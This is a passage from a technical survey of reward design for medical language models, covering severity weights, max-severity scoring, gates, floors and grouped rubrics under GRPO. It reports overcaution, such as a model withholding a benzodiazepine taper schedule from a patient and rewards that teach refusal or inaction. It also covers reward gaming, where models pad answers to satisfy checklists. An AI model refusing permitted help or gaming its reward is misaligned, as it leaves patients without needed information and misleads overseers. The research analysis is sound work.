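In a randomized study of 101 physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved treatment plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations the model had given them. So even when the model's answer is complete, the patient may not receive everything it recommends.

### What the 1:8:24 weights can justify

Wu and colleagues tried a grid of possible severity weights and looked for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. They then chose the lowest weights at which the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the rankings from neighbouring weights. These weights treat a severe harm as 24 times as bad as a mild one, but Wu and colleagues did not estimate that ratio from patient outcomes.

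This is a reasonable way to design a leaderboard, because the ranking doesn't depend on small differences in the weights. It gives much less support for using the same weights in a reward. Large weights also tend to produce stable rankings simply because, once severe errors dominate the score, increasing their penalty further changes little.

GRPO compares answers to a single prompt, and their ranking can depend heavily on the exact penalty. If the penalty is $h$ for the severe error and zero for omissions, A scores $17 - h$, B scores 10 and C scores 4. A ranks first if $h$ is below 7, second if it is between 7 and 13, and last if it is above 13. A ranking of models averaged over 100 cases is little help in choosing the right penalty for this patient.

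A stable ranking can also hide important differences. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could check treatment recommendations for 500 synthetic lung cancer cases. Its safety score gives the largest weight, 0.30, to not approving unsupported treatments, and changing each weight by 0.05 did not alter the ranking of systems. A GPT-4o system scored 90.1, close to the 92.4 of the paper's own rule-based system, even though GPT-4o recognised none of the 60 cases in which a treatment had good support but needed an oncologist's review. The rule-based system recognised 93% of them.

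### How well clinicians agree on severity

The concordance among the physicians who rated NOHARM's actions is good evidence that they agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, with 84% perfect or nearly perfect. They count three ratings as concordant if they fall within a three-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9. All three raters would then agree that a doctor should take the action, but the weight for leaving it out could be 1, 8 or 24. Even a "near perfect" set, such as 8, 8 and 9, includes two different weights.

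Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of severe harm are noisy, so they count an error as severe only if all three physicians do, and otherwise move it to the tier below. This protects the score from one unusually alarmed rater, but lets one unusually lenient rater reduce the penalty from 24 to 8. If the score were used as a reward, that would lower the confidence the model needs to make a claim from 96% to 89%. Averaging the three physicians' penalties would avoid such a large drop, but would give a single alarmed rater more influence.

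### The case for taking the maximum

Doshi rejects adding severities. The scale is *ordinal*, meaning it ranks errors without measuring the distances between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Any set of increasing numbers would preserve the order equally well, but the designer's choice of set can change the results of a sum.

When the score is the sum of the error weights, the choice of weights determines whether an answer with one severe error is worse than an answer with three moderate ones. The two are equally bad if a moderate error has a weight of 8 and a severe error has a weight of 24. With weights of 2 and 3, the answer with three moderate errors is worse, and with weights of 10 and 100, the answer with the severe error is worse. If the score is instead the highest severity in the answer, the answer with the severe error is worse under all three sets of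 weights.

Doshi therefore scores each answer by its maximum severity and separately reports how many categories of risk it contains. The six categories are instructions about treatment, warnings against combining drugs, doses, advice about how urgently to seek care, drugs known to be especially dangerous when misused, and overconfident statements. Each has written examples for different points on the scale, such as telling a patient to stop taking insulin (5) or suggesting a saline rinse (1).

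Taking the maximum severity avoids having to decide how much one harm counts relative to another, and it prevents the penalties for trivial errors from adding up to that for a severe one. But as with the minimum, a second severe error doesn't increase the penalty. Counting risk categories only partly fixes this, because two dangerous doses belong to the same category.

Doshi doesn't fully follow the ordinal argument either. Three language models judge each answer, and the framework averages their severity ratings for each category, then averages scores over 200 patient questions. The six models tested had mean scores between 1.24 and 1.43. The objection to adding severities was that it assumes the distances between points on the scale are meaningful, and averaging makes the same assumption. The median would have been more consistent with the argument.

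Using these scores directly as a penalty would also be a mistake, because they measure how much harm an answer could do if acted on, whether or not it is correct. In Doshi's examples, "do not take warfarin with this" has a severity of 4. Answer B's correct warning about ibuprofen would probably get a similar score, so a model trained to lower its maximum severity would learn to leave the warning out. A training system would first have to judge whether each claim is wrong, then apply the severity penalty only to the wrong ones.

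The judges also found some categories much harder to grade than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.71 on the severity of doses but only 0.31 on overconfident statements and 0.19 on high-risk drugs. Doshi is still checking the ratings against those of clinicians.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, use both a maximum and a weighted sum. Five language models rate each medical answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, and the system takes the median rating for each kind. An answer is "critical" if any of the seven medians reaches 0.4. The system also reports a weighted sum of the medians, with weights from 0.25 for misinformation to 0.05 for undermining trust in medical expertise and evidence. An answer with a median of 1 for misinformation and 0 for everything else would have a weighted sum of only 0.25,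 but it would still count as critical. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say they designed the weights from expert judgment, and they recommend checking them in a formal study with clinicians and ethicists.

### IatroBench and harm from saying too little

If a reward penalizes false statements heavily and omissions not at all, a model can easily avoid penalties by refusing to answer. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, compares this to defensive medicine, where doctors order unnecessary tests because the legal system punishes a missed test more than a needless one. The benchmark tests for the same pattern in language models by grading what they say and what they leave out on separate scales.

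Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios, and in most of them the medically useful answer conflicts with a model's likely caution. *Commission harm*, which comes from dangerous statements, is scored from 0 to 3. *Omission harm* is scored from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the model refused to engage with the person's situation at all. A response can get a 3 for omission harm if it tells someone to seek help that they have already said they can't get.

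In one scenario, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, for three years and has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and the next psychiatrist's appointment is six weeks away. When the patient asked how to reduce the dose, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five graded responses, although it explained the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. The average omission harm was 2.0. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, the model gave a schedule every time and the average fell to 0.2. The refusals weren't obviously wrong, since Gringras's reference answer says that ten days is too short for a safe full taper, but the model clearly withheld information from the patient that it could provide.

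Across all scenarios, Opus averaged 0.16 for commission harm and 0.79 for omission harm. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.60 and 2.28. The two scales have different lengths and definitions, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't show how much more harm its omissions would cause. Why the models left things out matters more for training. Llama 4 did badly with doctors as well as patients, which suggests that it often lacked the information. A penalty for omissions could teach Opus to include information it has but leaves out, but it might push Llama 4 to guess.

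These results depend heavily on the grader. The scores above come from Opus itself, using a detailed protocol that checks 6 to 8 critical actions per scenario. The benchmark's other judge, Gemini 3 Flash, used a simpler rubric and found no omission harm in 86.6% of the responses where Opus had found some. Two physicians used the simpler rubric on 100 responses and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.57 and 0.75 with Gemini, and 0.58 with each other). Gringras attributes the low scores to the rubric, which caps the score at 1 for a refusal that directs the person to usable help. If a reward used that rubric, raising the penalty for omissions wouldn't help much, because most omissions would have a severity of 0.

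Gringras also gives each scenario an *acuity weight* for how much is at stake, and multiplies the omission score by it. The weight is usually 4.0 for emergencies, 3.0 for questions about medication and 1.0 for cases where caution is correct. Gringras chose the weights, and the main findings are the same without them. In GRPO, the weight would multiply the omission penalty by the same number for every answer to a prompt. It could therefore make omissions matter more relative to other errors, but it couldn't distinguish a dangerous omission from a minor one within the same case.

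### Severity weights in training

NOHARM, IatroBench, *OpenMTB-Audit*, *No-Harm-Jury* and the frameworks of Doshi and of Lopez and colleagues all evaluate finished models, and none of the experiments described here used their scores as training rewards. Some medical training rewards are based on claims but don't distinguish them by harm. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write clinical notes, using as the reward an F1 score that counts every claim equally. *G-CARL* (2026), which explains medical reports to patients, likewise uses a reward that combines the precision and coverage of an answer's medical claims.

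Other fields also use error severity in training. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) is an early example. More recently, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images in detail. A judge compares each description with a reference description, lists the differences, and checks the image to see which description is right. The judge can also give each error one of three severity levels, so that an invented object or a wrong count is penalized more than awkward wording. Severity here means how badly the description fails, not how much harm it could do.

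If the judge finds $D$ differences, one version of the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i}{w_{\max} D}$$

where the sum covers the model's errors, $w_i$ is the weight of each, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. Dividing by $D$ makes this a weighted average, so an error of the highest severity costs $1/D$, exactly what any error costs under plain averaging. The weights only make smaller errors cheaper. If the same formula used the 20 claims in A and B and the four in C instead of differences, with weights of 1 and 24, A would score 0.95, B 0.99 and C 1.00. The dangerous answer would come last, but adding 20 harmless true claims would halve its penalty.

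Comparing a description with a reference lets the judge notice omissions, because a detail that appears only in the reference is a difference. In the experiments, rewards based on a single overall rating from 0 to 10 quickly made descriptions shorter, with fewer invented details but more missing facts. The *ClaimDiff-RL* rewards kept descriptions longer and better balanced the two kinds of error. Because the whole reward changed, these results don't isolate the effect of the severity weights.

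*Baichuan-M3* (2026) trains a medical model with claims weighted by *salience* rather than harm. The reward is minus the weighted share of claims that the verifier refutes or can't confirm. Each claim's weight is its similarity in meaning to the closest sentence in the answer. The weights are meant to penalize errors in core diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal ones, and to stop the model from diluting its errors with repetitive claims.

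But similarity seems a poor substitute for severity. The wrong year for warfarin and the false reassurance about ibuprofen would each closely match the sentence they came from, so both could get a high weight. The system also reuses earlier verdicts for claims that look equivalent. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that this can confuse claims with slightly different doses, and a small difference in dose may be what makes a claim dangerous.

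The same project uses a version of the maximum-severity rule for conversations in which the model questions a patient. If one exchange has several faults, only the most severe penalty applies, and it multiplies the reward for the whole conversation. A severe fault leaves about 10% of the reward for that exchange, and a slight one leaves about 90%. The example of a severe fault is repetition, so the penalties don't depend only on harm to the patient.

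*RadHiera* (2025) comes closer to weighting errors by harm. It trains a model to write medical reports and gives more weight to critical conditions, such as a collapsed lung, in the section that states the diagnosis. But it attaches the weights to conditions, and it can compare each report with a reference. An answer to a patient's question can contain almost any claim, so a system grading it would have to judge the severity of each error as it came up.

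The NOHARM benchmark has the expert ratings needed for severity weights, but only for 100 cases. To see what overfitting would look like, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small medical model on the publicly released cases. It scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the ones they had kept private.

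## Gates and grouped conditions: forbidding some errors to be offset

Under a severity-weighted sum, 18 true sentences about ankles were enough to lift answer A above answer B, although A still told a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe. A larger charge would only raise the number of sentences needed. A *gate* ends the trade. It sets the whole reward to a fixed low value, the *floor*, whenever the answer contains a critical error, and an ordinary rule scores the answers that pass. If the ordinary rule is averaging, the result is a *gated average*:

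$$r = \begin{cases} f & \text{if the answer contains a critical error} \\ S/T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the floor, $S$ the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. With a floor of 0, A scores 0, B scores 0.75 and C scores 1.00. The group's average is 0.58, so training makes A much less likely (−0.58), B a little more likely (+0.17) and C more likely still (+0.42). Unlike the all-or-nothing reward, which gave A and B the same score, the gate scores the dangerous answer (A) below the one with trivial errors (B).

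C still ranks first because it contains no false claims. If leaving out the ibuprofen warning also counts as a critical error, C drops to 0, the same as A. The average is then 0.25, and B, at 0.50 above it, is the only answer that training makes more likely.

Someone must decide which errors are critical, usually by taking the top tier of a harm scale. This cut-off affects the reward more than any single weight in a sum does, since moving one error across it changes A's reward from 0.90 to 0.

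### How a gate changes the confidence a claim needs

Answers that pass the gate compete under plain averaging, with all its incentives. Claims that would be critical if wrong face a much stricter test. Suppose the model has written an answer with 15 correct claims out of 20 and no critical error. It could add one more claim, which is either true or, with probability $c$, a critical error. The expected reward goes from $15/20$ to

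$$(1-c)\,\frac{16}{21} + c f$$

With a floor of 0, adding the claim raises the expected reward only if $c$ is below 1.6%, so the model's confidence must exceed 98.4%. With a floor of −1, the threshold is 99.3%. Under plain averaging, it would be 75%. The threshold also rises with the answer's length, because the gain from one more true claim shrinks while the possible loss stays the same. For an answer with 30 correct claims out of 40, the threshold is 99.2% at a floor of 0.

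This is a sensible standard for telling a patient that ibuprofen is safe, but less so for a useful dose that the model is 97% sure of, which it would learn to leave out. A mistaken warning is rarely critical, so warnings only have to beat the average. If a missing warning also fails the gate, leaving the warning out becomes riskier than including it. A model that is 90% sure ibuprofen is dangerous then has a 90% chance of getting the minimum reward if it doesn't mention the danger.

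### A floor of 0 and a floor of −1

GRPO compares answers with one another, so the effect of a floor depends on what the other answers can earn. The most important comparison is with saying nothing, which usually scores 0.

Take a hard question on which the model has a 40% chance of making a critical error and otherwise averages 0.5. With a floor of 0, answering has an expected reward of 0.30, so it beats declining. It would beat declining at a 99% chance of a critical error too, since a dangerous answer costs no more than an empty one. With a floor of −1, the expected reward is −0.10 and declining is better. In general, for an answer that averages $P$ when it passes, answering pays at a floor of −1 only if

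$$c < \frac{P}{1+P}$$

which is one third when $P$ is 0.5.

A floor of 0 therefore teaches the model to avoid critical errors when it has a safer answer to give, and a floor of −1 also teaches it to decline when it doesn't. Declining isn't always safe, as the NOHARM cases showed, so a designer who picks −1 should make sure that declining can also score −1 when it is harmful.

The lower floor also moves A further from the others, from 0.75 to 1.75 below B. In versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, this shrinks the gap between B and C from 0.59 to 0.28 standard deviations, so training puts more weight on avoiding A and less on choosing between B and C.

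### Gates in four medical systems

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, a team at Peking University and Ant Group and not either of the Chen teams met earlier, used a gate to score 92 questions about lung cancer. A typical question comes with about 12 things the answer should contain and seven errors it should avoid. The errors range from S1 (irrelevant) to S4 (critical, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take). If $h_i$ is 1 when the answer contains item $i$, and $g_j$ is 1 when it commits error $j$, the score is

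$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any S4 error} \\[4pt] \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \dfrac{\sum_i w_i h_i - \sum_j \lambda_j g_j}{\sum_i w_i}\right)\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lesser errors carry finite penalties $\lambda_j$ that grow with severity. The score can't go below 0, so an answer with enough lesser errors gets the same score as one that recommends a forbidden drug. The judges also count an S4 error when an answer fails to refute an unsafe suggestion. If the patient had asked whether to take ibuprofen, ignoring the question could therefore bring the score to 0.

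The gate covers only the listed critical errors, about two per question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never made one. Claude Opus 4 made 3.3% of those listed for factual questions and 25% of those listed for the hardest kind of question. There were only seven questions of the hardest kind, with about 16 listed critical errors in total, so the 25% is probably four errors. The automated judges agreed with a panel of clinicians on 90% of items. Chen, Sun and colleagues used the scores for evaluation, not training.

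*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) applies a gate to actions instead of text. The model works in a simulated emergency department, where it reads patient records, orders tests and drugs, and arranges transfers through 24 software tools. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, some marked safety-critical. The reward is the share of criteria met, or 0 if any safety-critical one fails. A criterion can require an action or forbid one, so the gate can penalize harmful omissions as well as harmful acts. One forbidden act is ordering a blood thinner for a patient whose aorta may be tearing.

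Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, trained with a gate. Their model, built on Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated patient, and an evaluator scores each turn on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning, accuracy and empathy. They worried that a weighted sum would average out catastrophic errors, so they used

$$r_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if safety is below } \epsilon \\ -0.75 & \text{if reasoning or accuracy is below } \epsilon \\ \sum_i w_i s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

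where $s_i$ is the score for quality $i$ and $\epsilon$ is the failure threshold. The second condition is broad. If five small errors pulled B's accuracy below the threshold, B would get −0.75, close to the −1 for a dangerous answer.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, charged for each safety violation instead of using a flat floor. Their reward is

$$r = \min\!\big(1+\beta,\ \max(0,\ S_1 + \alpha S_2)\big) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1+\beta$$

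where $S_1$ measures medical proficiency on a scale up to 1, $S_2$ counts extras such as empathy, and $S_3$ counts safety violations. The positive part can't exceed $1+\beta$, and one violation costs at least that much. So no answer with a violation can outscore one without, however good the rest of it is. At the minimum $\lambda$ the two can tie, if the unsafe answer is otherwise perfect and the safe one is worthless. When Geng and colleagues rank finished answers instead of computing a reward, they compare the number of violations first, and look at proficiency only if those are equal.

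### One critical error or five

A flat floor gives the same reward to an answer with one critical error and an answer with five, so the model gains nothing by cutting five to one and isn't penalized for critical errors after the first. If every answer sampled for a prompt has at least one, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group, as under the all-or-nothing reward. This is most likely on the hardest questions, where the model has the most to learn.

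*ProMedical* avoids this by penalizing each violation. With invented values of $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, and precision in place of proficiency, A scores 0.90 − 1.2 = −0.30. With four more violations and the same precision it would score −5.10, so each correction would raise the reward by 1.2. This method requires a count of violations. The count is stable on a fixed checklist, but an extractor could split one piece of bad advice into two claims, that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and that the patient may take it, and the advice would then be penalized twice. Such double counting doesn't affect a flat gate.

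A product of vetoes is another way to write a gate. It multiplies the ordinary score by a factor for each condition:

$$r = \frac{S}{T} \times v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_m$$

If each $v_j$ is 0 or 1, this is the gated average with a floor of 0. If a failed condition instead multiplies the score by, say, 0.3, A falls to 0.27 after one failure and 0.002 after five. The rule now separates one failure from five, but the difference between four and five is too small to matter. An excellent answer with one critical error can also outscore a poor but safe one again.

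| | What the gate checks | After one critical failure | After five | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Sun and colleagues | Listed critical errors | 0 | 0 | Evaluation |
| Dent | Safety-critical actions and omissions | 0 | 0 | Evaluation |
| Lai and colleagues | Safety score for each turn | −1 | −1 | Training |
| Geng and colleagues | Number of safety violations | At most 0 | At most $-4\lambda$ | Training |

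Both training projects report large gains, but neither main result isolates the effect of the veto. *DOCTOR-R1* raised Qwen3-8B's HealthBench score from 25.1 to 36.3, and to 32.6 without the per-turn reward, but removing that reward removes all eight scores along with the veto. *ProMedical* raised the same base model's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%, but it used a new dataset and a new reward model as well as the new formula.

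### HealthCraft's results and its warning about training

*HealthCraft* shows how often capable models fail a strict gate. It has 195 tasks with 2,255 criteria, 515 of them safety-critical, and Dent ran each model three times on each task.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every criterion (%) | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| Runs that failed the safety gate (%) | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |

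Among runs that passed the gate, the average reward was about 0.87 for Claude and 0.83 for GPT-5.4 (the overall average reward divided by the share of runs that passed). A typical run therefore either does most things right and scores well, or makes one critical mistake and scores 0. Dent says the models often met 10 of 11 criteria but scored 0 because the eleventh was safety-critical.

On tasks with many steps, Claude met every criterion in 1.0% of runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The models usually met 40 to 60% of the individual criteria but almost never passed the gate, because each task has many steps where one mistake reduces the reward to 0. This is informative as a benchmark result, but using the same score as a training reward would give GRPO many groups in which every reward is 0.

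A gate also makes bugs in the surrounding software more harmful. One of six bugs in an earlier version made some safety-critical criteria impossible to meet, which forces the reward to 0 whatever the model does. After Dent fixed all six, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.264 to 0.546, while Claude's fell from 0.730 to 0.634. He didn't test the fixes separately, so we don't know how much that one bug contributed.

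Dent warns against using this reward for training as it stands. Most of the original tasks call for action, so he wrote ten more in which the right response is mostly restraint, such as not ordering a head scan after a minor knock. He expected models to meet about 65% of the new criteria. In 60 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 met 92.9% of them, and 96.2% of those that only forbid something. He argues that a model rewarded for meeting these criteria would learn to avoid particular well-known mistakes instead of learning clinical judgment.

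That is a prediction, because he ran no training. GRPO would reduce part of the effect, since a criterion that every answer in a group meets cancels out. The bigger danger is that an agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition. If a task has six prohibitions and four required actions, and none of those actions is safety-critical, doing nothing earns 0.6. An agent that does all four actions well but has a 50% chance of breaking a safety-critical prohibition averages only 0.5, so training would favour doing nothing.

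The restraint tasks revealed serious mistakes. In four of six runs, the models started an insulin infusion for a patient with normal glucose and acidosis caused by alcohol and starvation. In two of six, they ordered a clot-dissolving drug for a patient whose stroke-like symptoms came from low blood sugar. The prohibitions are useful for finding such errors even if they make poor rewards. Before anyone trains on the environment, Dent wants tests that compare hard gates with soft ones, give prohibitions different weights, and check for reward hacking. He also notes that the simulated ordering tool can silently create duplicate orders when an agent retries, which training might encourage.

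### Keeping the criteria and changing only how they combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on compensation. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, each with a checklist of some 20 to 30 criteria. A language model judged every criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

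with $s_i = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $i$, and the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid.

They tested the trained models on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria specific to each question, the same kind that training rewarded. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that practising doctors wrote and that training never used. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

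Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early; in a rerun, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which requires a referral that isn't buried in text.

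Judges given no criteria also preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where its preference was consistent, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

### Why grouping changes what is worth learning

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model meets criterion $i$. Under the weighted sum, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

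$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

This rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or on the rest of the answer. At equal weights, a correct decision about urgency adds as much reward as a reminder to drink water, though the reminder is much easier for a model to learn.

The proposed alternative, *ProRubric*, sorts the checklist into between two and five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns credit only if all its criteria hold. Let $q_i = 1$ when the answer complies with criterion $i$ (by meeting it, or by avoiding it if the weight is negative) and 0 otherwise, and let $u_k$ be group $k$'s share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs. The reward is then

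$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \sum_k u_k \prod_{i \text{ in group } k} q_i$$

If the model complies with each criterion independently of the others, raising $p_i$ for a criterion in group $k$ now pays at the rate

$$u_k \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the same group.

Suppose a group of four criteria carries half the total weight. The model meets three of them 90% of the time and the fourth, the ibuprofen warning, 10% of the time. Raising the chance of the warning increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.36. Raising the chance of any of the other three increases it at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.04. If the four criteria were summed with equal weights instead, the rate would be 0.125 for each. Grouping makes improving the warning nine times as valuable as improving one of the easy criteria, as long as the model nearly always meets the others.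 If it usually fails most of the group, improving any one criterion adds little reward.

Before training, a language model writes one paragraph for each group of conditions, and the judge returns a single verdict on each paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which voids the group if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, regardless of what else it contains.

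This method applies a gate within each group but still adds the group scores together. One training question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria form four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the tests to expect and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails only the emergency group scores 174/233 = 0.75, while one that fails only the possible causes group scores 0.49. The model can no longer make up for a missed emergency with isolated facts, but it can still do so with a complete discussion of causes and tests.

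### Testing the reward before training

The researchers also tested, without any training, which changes to an answer raise or lower each reward. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The middle column uses the original criteria word for word, grouped so that all must hold.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
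|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing shouldn't change the reward, so differences of about one point mean little. Naming an item raises the reward substantially under the weighted sum but doesn't raise it once the criteria are grouped. The failure clauses heavily penalize the unnecessary test.

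The row for deleted advice is more worrying. Deleting the most important sentence barely lowers the score under the weighted sum, and lowers it by only 2.2 points under ProRubric. Based on the formula, this may be because the untrained model's answer already fails the group that contains the key advice, so deleting the advice can't reduce that group's credit any further. If so, grouping would protect the advice only after the model has learned to do well on the rest of the group.

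This kind of test takes little compute and would work equally well for a claim-based reward. A designer could delete the ibuprofen warning from a set of answers, or add ten true sentences about ankles, and check how the score changes before any training.

### How much grouping recovered

Each trained model in the table is an average over three runs.

| Qwen3-4B trained with | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
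|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

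Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, and the full method recovered 10.8. Coverage was also higher than under the weighted sum, so the improvement didn't come from neglecting the checklist. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

This is strong evidence that adding up separate criteria caused much of the harm, but weaker evidence for strict gates. Giving each group of criteria partial credit worked about as well as requiring every criterion in the group, and so did showing the judge the original checklist and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not claim that the strict version is better. In all the successful rewards, no criterion earns credit alone. Merging all the criteria into one group matched ProRubric on appropriateness,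 but in about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer got the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups.

ProRubric also remained 17 points below the untrained model. Its answers were three times as long as the originals, because material that completes another group still earns reward. The two judges disagreed when given no criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

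### Length, judges, weights and the KL penalty

Excessive answer length does not seem to explain these results. Halving the maximum length under the weighted sum shortened answers by 42% but barely raised appropriateness, from 26.0 to 27.1. ProRubric also won 83% of decided medical comparisons when both models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens.

The choice of judge changes the size of the effect but not its direction. GPT-5.6-luna is harsher, giving the untrained model 33.7, the weighted sum 14.4, ProRubric 20.3 and simple grouping 22.4. Simple grouping scored higher than ProRubric here, so ProRubric's advantage over it may depend on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with individual doctors almost as well as doctors agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's own measure).

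Severity weighting within the sum didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicate items to zero, and gave unnecessary tests a weight of −1, but appropriateness stayed at 25.3. This shows that a modest reweighting can still allow errors to be offset. It doesn't rule out severity weights in general, because a factor of three is small next to NOHARM's 24 and the penalty for unnecessary tests applied to only 2.6% of the criteria.

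The main runs had no KL penalty, so the researchers tried adding one.

| KL strength $\beta$ | Weighted sum: appropriateness | Weighted sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

They conclude that the penalty helps the weighted sum only by stopping the model from learning. That is mostly right, although at $\beta = 0.04$ coverage is still slightly above the untrained model's 26.6. At that strength ProRubric's lead falls to 4.3 points, below the 5 points they had set in advance as the test of their claim. The most attractive compromise in the table is ProRubric with $\beta = 0.01$, which keeps about half the gain in coverage and loses only 6 points of appropriateness.

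Two further results suggest that the combining rule explains only part of the problem. First, appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping, when the weighted sum gained a single criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person. The comparison favors this criterion because it matches almost exactly what the test measures, but a designer who knows what the checklist lacks can evidently fix a good part of the problem by adding it. Second, plain fine-tuning on a published set of answers, each the best of six by checklist score, reached an appropriateness of 66.3, above the untrained model, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. It did worse elsewhere, losing 12 points at 8 billion parameters on a test of graduate-level science, where ProRubric gained 7.

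The pattern also varied by subject. On a common set of four general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Many medical criteria require only that the answer mention something, so they are easy to satisfy. Scientific criteria tend to require a derivation, and grouping those criteria as originally worded recovered only about 3 points.

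### From checklist criteria to extracted claims

These systems all score checklist items, actions or general qualities that somebody defined in advance. None of them extracts claims from an answer and combines the verdicts on them. The appropriateness scores measure clarity and focus as well as safety, so a fall of 28 points doesn't mean that the trained model made more dangerous errors.

The argument about sums does apply to individual claims. Summing over claims leaves even more room to offset errors, since a checklist has a limited number of easy items while an answer can contain any number of true sentences. A gate against critical false claims also applies, provided the verifier can judge how severe an error is when nobody listed it beforehand.

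Grouping is harder to transfer from checklists to extracted claims. An answer that omits a required ibuprofen warning fails its checklist group, but if the groups contain only claims extracted from the answer, omitting the warning removes one claim that could have been wrong. Requiring every claim on a topic to hold would therefore bring back the weakest-link rule within each topic, and the model could protect its score by saying less about each.

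The earlier four-item checklist for the patient on warfarin could use both grouping and a gate. Resting and icing the ankle would form one group, and knowing when to see a doctor and avoiding ibuprofen another, with equal weights. A plain sum gives A 0.75, B 1.00 and C 0.50. With the groups, A loses its credit for saying when to see a doctor because it doesn't say to avoid ibuprofen, so it ties with C at 0.50. A gate on A's false reassurance, with a floor of 0, then puts this dangerous answer below the incomplete answer, C. B, which includes the warning, scores highest, provided the checklist includes ibuprofen.

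## What wrong verdicts and the training update do to each rule

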